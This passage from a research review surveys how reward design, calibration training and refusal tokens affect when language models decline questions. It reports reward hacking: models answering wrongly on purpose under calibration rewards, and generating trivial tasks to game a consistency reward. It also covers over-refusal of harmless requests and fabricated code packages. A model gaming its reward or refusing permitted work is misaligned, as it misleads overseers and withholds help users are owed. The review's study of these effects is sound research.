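At a penalty of 3, the model gains 276 points by declining every question and only 6 more by learning which ones to answer, so training will mostly teach it to decline. A model that knows 60 of the 100 answers gains 60 points by declining every question and another 60 by learning which ones to answer. Declining is also hard to unlearn. If the model declines in all eight responses to a question, every response earns the average reward, so training has nothing to reinforce even if the model knows the answer.

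### A reward with three outcomes

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a two-way reward (1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else) with a three-way one (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They also made a version of R-Tuning, in which the model learned to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all of 256 attempts. The table shows Llama's average results over the four sets when it was given no documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

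| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning version | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention, as the calculation predicts. It may also help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues found less abstention in reasoning models. The R-Tuning version and the model trained with the three-way reward abstained about equally often, but only the three-way model became more accurate on the questions it answered. The R-Tuning version lost about the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. The three-way reward therefore made the model better at choosing which questions to answer, as well as making it abstain more. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from better recall, because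 the two-way reward also raised the number of right answers.

The improvement carried over to datasets that Llama had not trained on. On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while right answers stayed at about 44%. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9% and right answers only from 34.0% to 33.2%. The model trained with the three-way reward did not carry its habit of abstaining from these factual questions over to school mathematics, where it abstained on 2.7% of problems, compared with 91.3% for the R-Tuning version.

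The drop in right answers was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% to 18.6% on average, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. Wei and colleagues also trained two models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on CRAG with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 45% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B and to 16% for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama gave slightly more right answers than before, while Qwen gave seven fewer per hundred questions.

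The reward for abstaining can also be adjusted, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues made this change for Llama-3.1-8B, with documents provided, its right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5% and its wrong ones from 19.4% to 15.8%. About 63% of the answers it gave up were therefore right. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but 63% is below the 75% threshold, so abstaining on those questions earned more reward than answering them.

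Training on the model's current responses seems to matter too. Wei and colleagues also tried preference training on a fixed set of pairs, the general method Microsoft used for phi-4. Afterward, 43.7% of Llama's answers on CRAG with documents were wrong, almost the same as before training. With the three-way reward, 19.4% were wrong.

### When a model stops answering

A faulty grader can make a model abstain on almost everything. Wei and colleagues normally graded answers with a language model. When they replaced it with a simple matching rule, Llama answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, so it abstained on about 96%.

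Matching rules reject right answers that use unexpected wording. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, but the grader rejects a third of its right answers. The model then earns the point only 40% of the time, below the 50% threshold, so it does better by abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of 62 answers that exact matching had marked wrong. A human reviewer, assisted by ChatGPT, judged 40 of them correct. The sample was not representative, so this share is not a general error rate, but the problem is not rare.

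A reward that works for stronger models can also leave weak models answering very few questions. In an earlier phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The test used a stated threshold t of 0.6 or 0.8, and a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention scored 0. After training that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the models averaged about −0.14 and −0.37 per question on TriviaQA, respectively. After training with a penalty for wrong answers, they averaged −0.004 and −0.034. The penalty removed nearly all of the loss, but both models still scored below the 0 they would have earned by never answering. Qwen3-14B, trained with a penalty, reached +0.034.

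### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

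Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that if the squared term counts for more than the point for being right, a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If the squared term counts double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.12 on average, even if the model correctly states 30% confidence, while an absurd answer given with almost 0% confidence scores about 0. Small models face many questions where their chance of being right is this low. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards exploited them on some questions in ordinary datasets.

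Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that each came with eight paragraphs. For many of the questions, they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The model was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points instead of 37.

A model can narrow this gap without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.50 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.69 for the model trained with the new reward. But the probability that the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer already had an AUROC of 0.72, so the training mostly taught the model to state information that was already available. The benefit was larger on six other sets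 of questions, where stated confidence did better than the word probabilities (0.68 against 0.60).

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, ran a harder test of whether the skill carries over. They trained Qwen3-4B with essentially the same reward on mathematics problems alone, then tested it on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The model became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%.

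The confidence figures carried over less well. The gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 46 percentage points, down from 82. Wu and colleagues compare this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a similar gap but got 55% of the questions right. If the 4-billion-parameter model declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, and each wrong answer lost a point, it would score about −40 per 100 questions. That is much better than −80 before training, but still worse than the 0 it would score by declining every question.

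### Stating the price in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method, based on Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the prompt. During training, they varied the threshold given in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO normally divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions, and an abstention scores 0. At a 50% threshold a wrong answer loses 1 point, which puts it 0.5 below the average. At 90% it loses 9 points, which puts it 4.5 below. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so the division gives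 −1 in both cases. Most groups contain only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model gets almost no information about the size of the penalty.

Skipping the division fixes this. The penalties for wrong answers at high thresholds are then large enough to dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually shrink the rewards at those thresholds during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight datasets. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

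The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. On competition mathematics, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of obscure factual questions, the average score rose from −0.213 with ordinary reinforcement learning to −0.107, where declining to answer scores 0. But when the model did answer, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the ordinary version, so nearly all of the gain came from answering less often. A version with 30 billion parameters also scored below zero.

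### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses a reward that needs no answer key. The model invents tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so a split of six to two earns 0.75. Kale and Dhami ran up to 30 rounds of this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

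Llama's judgements matched its own earlier classification of a task 33.6% of the time before training and at best 43.1% afterwards. The 28% gain that Kale and Dhami report for Llama is relative, and equals 9.5 percentage points. Qwen's rate rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. On SelfAware, a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. F1 combines the share of target questions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The test had 500 questions of each kind, so a program that flagged every question would score 66.7%.

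The reward measures consistency, so a model that always calls a task feasible gets the full reward even if it always fails at the task. Kale and Dhami saw a version of this problem when the models began to produce very easy or very complicated tasks on which agreement was certain, and they had to filter these tasks out. The published settings also give a temperature of zero for the eight judgements, which would normally make them identical, so it is unclear how much disagreement the reward had to correct.

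"Infeasible" also covers tasks declined for reasons other than ignorance. One of Qwen's infeasible tasks was extracting social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails, and declining that is a policy refusal. The study did not count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions, so its results do not show whether the models became better at declining questions they can't answer correctly.

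### A threshold applied after training

A developer can avoid retraining the model by adding a separate step that estimates the chance that each answer is right. The model still answers every question, but the system shows the answer only if the estimate is above a threshold. A user can change the threshold at any time, and the model's stored facts stay the same. This method requires an extra calculation for each answer.

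Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning in Qwen3-14B. Their simplest filter prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". A formula fitted to 500 graded answers then converts the result into a calibrated confidence. They also used 8,000 graded examples to train a selector, a modified copy of the model, to judge answers. They tried four variants of reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, running each variant from three random starting points.

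The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The numbers of right and wrong answers are per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. Scoring follows the earlier tests, so declining to answer scores 0.

| Method | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ right | NQ wrong | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
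| Threshold stated in prompt, no training | 45.3 | 34.1 | −0.141 | 14.8 | 42.3 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 21.5 | 6.1 | +0.009 | 5.2 | 4.9 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | +0.024 | 3.9 | 6.8 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | +0.042 | 5.4 | 4.1 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed about eleven more right answers per hundred than the calibrated filter, with no more wrong ones. The selector was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the filter. Calibrating the filter lowered its confidence scores without changing which answers it ranked highest, so the system showed 20% of its answers instead of 71%.

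The best reinforcement learning variant did about as well as the calibrated filter, but the results varied so much between starting points that Terven and colleagues draw no conclusion about which variant works best. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the best variant answered by only two percentage points. The share fell just as much for a variant whose reward ignored the threshold. The form of the reward may be a reason, because He and colleagues tried a reward of the same form throughout training and it also failed to teach their model to distinguish thresholds. The small number of training questions may have contributed too.

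On NQ (Natural Questions), which Terven and colleagues used only for testing, none of the methods scored better than declining every question. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its confidence was too high. At the 65% threshold, about 46% of the answers it showed were wrong by exact matching, when no more than 35% should have been. Correcting the grading errors found in the review raised the selector's score to −0.004. A developer who moves a filter to a new kind of question would therefore need some graded answers of that kind to recalibrate it.

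## How admitting ignorance relates to refusing and complying with requests

Besides training on factual questions, a chat model is trained to carry out some requests and refuse others, which could change how readily it admits ignorance. Rewarding full, helpful answers might make it less likely to decline anything. Training it to refuse harmful requests might make it abstain more often, or refuse harmless ones.

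### Whether helpfulness training discourages declining

The proposed cause of models' reluctance to admit ignorance is how human raters choose between responses in preference training. A full answer with names and dates looks more useful than "I don't know", and a rater who doesn't check the facts may choose it even if it is false. Suppose raters notice 40% of false answers. They will then prefer a false answer to "I don't know" the other 60% of the time, and training will make the model more likely to guess. If that habit generalises, the model may also stop pointing out that a request is impossible or lacks a necessary detail.

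*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) asserts that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful, but its experiment did not test this. The prompts stated the penalty for a wrong answer and allowed abstention, yet the 11 leading models tested rarely abstained reliably. Rewards for correct answers could equally explain this result, because they discourage abstention even without human raters.

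Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to separating these causes by testing Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Compared with the Llama 3.1 base model, the training as a whole increased abstention on questions that called for it, except those that lacked necessary context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention. That stage doesn't use human preferences, so raters who favour full answers cannot have caused the reduction.

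Preference training can also make a model decline much more often, as it did with the OLMo 3 7B model that Becker and colleagues tested. So the effect seems to depend on which responses the preference data favours. A better test of the proposed cause would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of responses, using preferences from raters who checked the facts for one copy and from raters who didn't for the other.

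Learning to follow instructions may make small models abstain too readily. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", they chose it almost as often. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

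When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on. Guessing would get 50% right, so the models could probably solve only about a third of these problems, and many of the abstentions may have been justified. Ling and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models and concluded that the effect emerges during instruction tuning and is weaker in larger models.

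### Impossible questions that models answer anyway

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), Du and Hu tested whether models answer impossible questions because they don't detect the problem. They wrote mathematics and Python questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair used the same operation, but one had an answer and the other broke a rule, for example by dividing by zero. Models often answered both. One model gave the cotangent of −540° as 0, although it is undefined.

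A single direction in the hidden state separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model replied. This direction is the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of question, after removing the variation that answerable questions have in common, such as topic and phrasing. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, it had an average AUROC of 0.94. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored 0.88 on mathematics and 0.84 on code. Every model with at least 7 billion parameters scored above 0.90 on mathematics, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.99.

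The table shows how often four of the models acknowledged the problem, for example by saying that a value was undefined. The percentages come from about 50 impossible questions of each type, and a language model helped label the replies.

| Model | Parameters | Acknowledged the problem, mathematics | Acknowledged the problem, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 42% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 58% | 54% |
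| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 58% | 48% |

Overall, the models answered slightly more than half of the impossible questions as if nothing were wrong. The smallest model acknowledged problems least often, but models with a stronger internal signal did not reliably acknowledge them more often. On mathematics, Mistral-7B had the weakest signal of the four models (0.91), yet it acknowledged problems as often as Qwen3-14B (0.99).

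Du and Hu then compared the impossibility direction with the direction other researchers had linked to policy refusals, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.087, so the two signals are nearly independent. The impossibility direction was more similar, at about 0.40, to the direction separating questions where a model acknowledged the problem from questions it simply answered. None of the replies was a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer".

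The impossibility signal can still change what a model writes. When the researchers added it to Mistral-7B's state, the share of answerable questions the model treated as invalid rose by 33 percentage points on mathematics and 35 on code, compared with a random change of the same size. Subtracting it reduced correct acknowledgements of impossibility by 38 points on mathematics and 44 on code. The effect was less consistent in the other three models. Du and Hu conclude that the models have the information but don't reliably use it to decline.

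In six pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models, the impossibility and policy-refusal directions were already nearly independent after pretraining, and fine-tuning changed the angle between them only slightly. Helpfulness training therefore probably didn't break an existing link between them, and it may have done little to create one.

The internal signal may partly reflect the wording of the questions. Du and Hu ruled out length and difficulty as explanations, but unlike Kazei, they did not compare their probe with a classifier that reads only the text. Such a classifier could easily detect a zero after a division sign without representing that division by zero is impossible.

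We also can't infer much from this result about how models respond when they don't know a fact, because division by zero is impossible for every model, while the facts a model lacks, such as people's birthdays, vary from model to model. When the researchers gave the same four models questions with passages that didn't contain the answers, each model clearly abstained on at most four of about 50 questions.

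### Requests for code that cannot exist

Programmers can also ask for something impossible without knowing it, for example by naming a software package that nobody has published. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that could not be met as stated and 91 similar ones that could. Some of the 270 asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked for packages or language features that don't exist, and a smaller group included misspelled names of real packages.

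The models fabricated something in 54% of their replies to the impossible requests and declined in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave another valid answer, such as correcting a misspelled name. The study calls declining "refusal", but it counts as abstention here because no policy forbids these requests.

The table gives the results by size. The overall share declined is an average of the published figures for each model.

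| Size | Models | Fabricated, all | Declined, all | Fabricated, theoretical limits | Fabricated, invented packages and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 12% | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 44% | 32% | 61% |

DeepCoder, the only model with 14 billion parameters, did about as badly as the smallest ones, fabricating 74% of the time and declining 13%. Larger models were much better at detecting theoretical limits, but improved less at detecting invented names. When asked about invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the smallest group of models fabricated 100% of the time and the largest group 85%. Many textbooks cover theoretical limits, but detecting an invented package name requires knowing which packages exist or checking a registry.

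Size does not account for all of these differences. Dasu and colleagues compressed every model with up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter but ran the larger ones at full precision. The four smallest models are also older (2023 and 2024) than the largest (2025 and 2026). Comparisons within a model family are more informative, but their results are mixed. The fabrication rate fell from 69% in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to 37% in the 32-billion-parameter version, but was 46% in both gpt-oss models, which have about 21 and 117 billion parameters.

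Only one of the 1,547 replies to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so avoiding unnecessary refusals did not require the models to decline as rarely as they did. About 5% of these replies contained fabrications, rising to 16% for CodeLlama 7B. These coding models could probably decline impossible requests more often without withholding much useful code. By contrast, small models that decline factual questions often withhold many correct answers.

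Some models pointed out the problem and then wrote the code anyway. These cases made up 19% of all fabrications, or about 10% of the replies to impossible requests. Their share of fabrications was 4% in the two oldest 7-billion-parameter models and reached 29% in the three models that fabricated least. Dasu and colleagues think this suggests that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. The percentages are approximate, because their automatic judge agreed with a human on only 67% of these finer labels, compared with 94% on whether a reply was a fabrication.

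The wording of the request also affected the fabrication rate, which was 64% when the request was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. This fits the idea that models comply more readily with work that sounds already approved. But a deadline or an instruction from a technical lead raised the rate less than the documentation wording did, so pressure from the user cannot be the whole explanation. Each request appeared with only one wording.

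The failure matters in practice because attackers can publish harmful software under package names that models tend to invent. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted a request for a nonexistent package called "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave instructions for installing and configuring it, along with a security tip.

A small model that can use tools, such as a calculator or a calendar, could make a similar mistake by calling a tool it doesn't have. Judging by the package tests, it might do so if the tool's name sounded plausible. But developers usually list the available tools in the prompt, so the model could check the name against the list instead of relying on memory. To test this, researchers would need requests that require an unlisted tool and similar requests that the listed tools can handle.

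### Whether one kind of refusal spreads to another

*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024) groups several reasons for declining and introduces CoCoNot, a set of training and test requests. CoCoNot covers unsafe requests, incomplete requests, questions without a definite answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. It also includes harmless requests that resemble those a model should decline.

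In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used CoCoNot to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how often the model declined different kinds of request after ordinary chat training alone, with about 10,000 CoCoNot examples of declining added, and with about 1,000 examples of answering harmless requests that resemble ones it should decline added as well.

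| Kind of request | Chat training only | With examples of declining | With harmless lookalikes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Incomplete | 38% | 92% | 87% |
| No definite answer | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 41% | 86% | 88% |
| Harmless lookalikes | 1% | 32% | 18% |

Training the model to decline made it refuse many harmless requests. Training it on examples of answering similar requests only partly corrected this. The training data mixed policy refusals with abstentions, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the unnecessary refusals.

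In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues trained the model to decline only time-related questions, either about events after its training cutoff or with an unclear time frame. With about 2,000 examples, the share of ordinary TriviaQA questions it declined rose from about 0% to 15%, and the share of other CoCoNot requests from about 40% to 50%. Even 200 examples had some effect. When the researchers added an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer, the training no longer made it decline other kinds of requests more often.

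Declining one kind of request can therefore lead a model to decline others. The researchers count all the extra TriviaQA refusals as mistakes, though the model may not have known some of the answers.

The experiment does not test whether, conversely, training on policy refusals alone raises abstention. Du and Hu's two directions are nearly independent, which is a reason to expect little carry-over, at least for impossible questions. But Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained readily in *PHANTOMBENCH*, also complied with the fewest harmful requests of the 16 models and settings in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, though one model is not much evidence that abstaining and refusing reflect a shared habit. Very small models may also confuse the two kinds of declining, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did when it labelled 67% of its replies in *Know2Guess* as policy refusals.

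To test whether learning to refuse harmful requests helps a small model admit ignorance, researchers could fine-tune it only on such refusals, then count how often it declines to answer questions about facts it knows and facts it doesn't. If it declined more often only when it didn't know the fact, the training would have helped it act on the limits of its knowledge. An equal rise in both would indicate a general reluctance to answer.

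### Setting each kind of refusal separately

A developer who wants fewer policy refusals but more abstentions would normally have to change the training data and retrain the model. Refusal tokens make this unnecessary. During fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues put one special marker before responses that decline and another before ordinary answers. The model learned to produce the appropriate marker first and then a matching response.

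Developers can adjust how readily the model declines by setting a threshold for the probability of the refusal marker. The program inserts the marker whenever its probability exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model declines even when the marker's probability is only 0.11, whereas with a threshold of 0.9 it declines only when the marker is very likely.

If a model has a separate marker for each reason to decline, its developer can adjust how often it declines for each one. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for requests without a definite answer and requests that treat the model as a person. The table compares the results with the same model's normal behaviour, and with a second model that had a single refusal marker and the same low threshold.

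| Kind of request | Separate markers, normal use | Threshold lowered for two kinds | Single marker, threshold lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definite answer | 86% | 94% | 89% |
| Treats the model as a person | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| Unsafe | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Incomplete | 89% | 90% | 95% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| Harmless lookalikes | 12% | 12% | 23% |

The separate markers raised the two chosen rates without noticeably increasing refusals of harmless requests. With the single marker, lowering the threshold made the model decline more requests of every kind. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same questions they reported results on, so the benefit may be smaller on new questions.

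The marker also does not fully determine the response. The single-marker model declined in 46 of 323 cases after an answering marker and answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after a refusal marker. Many of those 29 answers were replies to requests for a personal opinion, where the model said it had none and then summarised the evidence.

Separate markers could let a developer control abstention and policy refusal independently, but CoCoNot's categories depend on the request and are the same for every model. To train a marker for missing facts, the developer would first have to find out what that model knows, as Microsoft did for phi-4. Adjusting the threshold would then change how often the model abstained, but which questions it abstained on would depend on how well it had learned to tell known facts from unknown ones.

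### Replies between an invention and "I don't know"

A model has more options than inventing an answer or giving a bare "I don't know". The table lists four.

| Form of reply | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | "Toledo District is in Belize, but I don't know its capital." | The added information may be false |
| Marked uncertainty | "It may be Punta Gorda, but I'm not sure." | The model may misjudge how sure to sound |
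| Clarifying question | "How much does your dog weigh?" | It cannot supply a fact the model lacks |
| Offer to search | "I don't know, but I can look it up." | The search may not find the answer |

A partial answer gives the user something useful, but a small model may also invent facts in it, as happened in some of the abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked. Giving a guess and marking it as uncertain works best for facts the model has half learned, because the guess has a fair chance of being right.

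Clarifying questions help when the user has left something out. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and then clarify. The model had the strongest overall results on the paper's own test of such questions, and was competitive with or better than much larger models. Because the training targeted this behaviour directly, the result supports the view that a small model can learn useful ways to decline without first becoming much more knowledgeable.

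Studies differ in how they count these intermediate replies. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and some partial answers as abstention, while Dasu and colleagues count a warning followed by code for a nonexistent package as a fabrication. A model that always adds a warning before answering could therefore look very cautious in one study and careless in the other.

According to the summary by Li and colleagues, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that users often considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested another direction. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that users preferred safe, general information to a direct refusal with no explanation. The second comparison concerns policy refusals, so users may not have the same preference when a model admits ignorance. They may feel judged when told that a rule forbids an answer,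 whereas "I don't know" describes what the model knows.

Small models may be especially likely to refuse without giving a reason, which users dislike. Li and colleagues examined how models refused 200 harmful requests and found that 77% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals gave no reason. The figure was 68% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and both models often used a stock sentence, so their training probably matters more than their size. Across all the models, only 1% of refusals cited a lack of ability or knowledge, so such refusals give a model few examples of how to admit ignorance.

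User ratings alone are also a poor guide to whether a model should guess. A user who doesn't know someone's birthplace may prefer an invented one to "I don't know" until the mistake causes trouble. A fairer study would give people a task and have the model respond with a plain "I don't know", a hedged guess or an offer to search. Researchers would measure how long people took and how many errors remained, and ask for ratings only after telling participants which answers were false.

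### The case for a forthcoming model and for a cautious one

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do the user. If someone is trying to remember the title of a film and will recognise it when they see it, a wrong guess might do a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The model should then answer if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. For the dose of a medicine, a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which raises the threshold to 90%. A small model with a 30% chance of being right on each question should guess the film and decline to give the dose.

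A model that tends to answer rather than decline is most useful when the user can check its suggestions quickly. It may also be the better choice on a phone without an internet connection, where declining leaves the user with nothing. Caution has drawbacks outside factual questions too, since training Qwen3-4B to stay within its knowledge also made it decline some requests for creative writing. A model could avoid some of these problems by marking its guesses as uncertain, provided its confidence had some relation to its accuracy.

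The argument for caution is stronger when a small model answers questions about obscure facts. Most of its answers will be wrong, and the user can't identify the few correct ones from the wording. A warning may also be lost when someone copies the answer into a document. Code is especially risky because a program may install whatever package the model names before anyone reads the reply.
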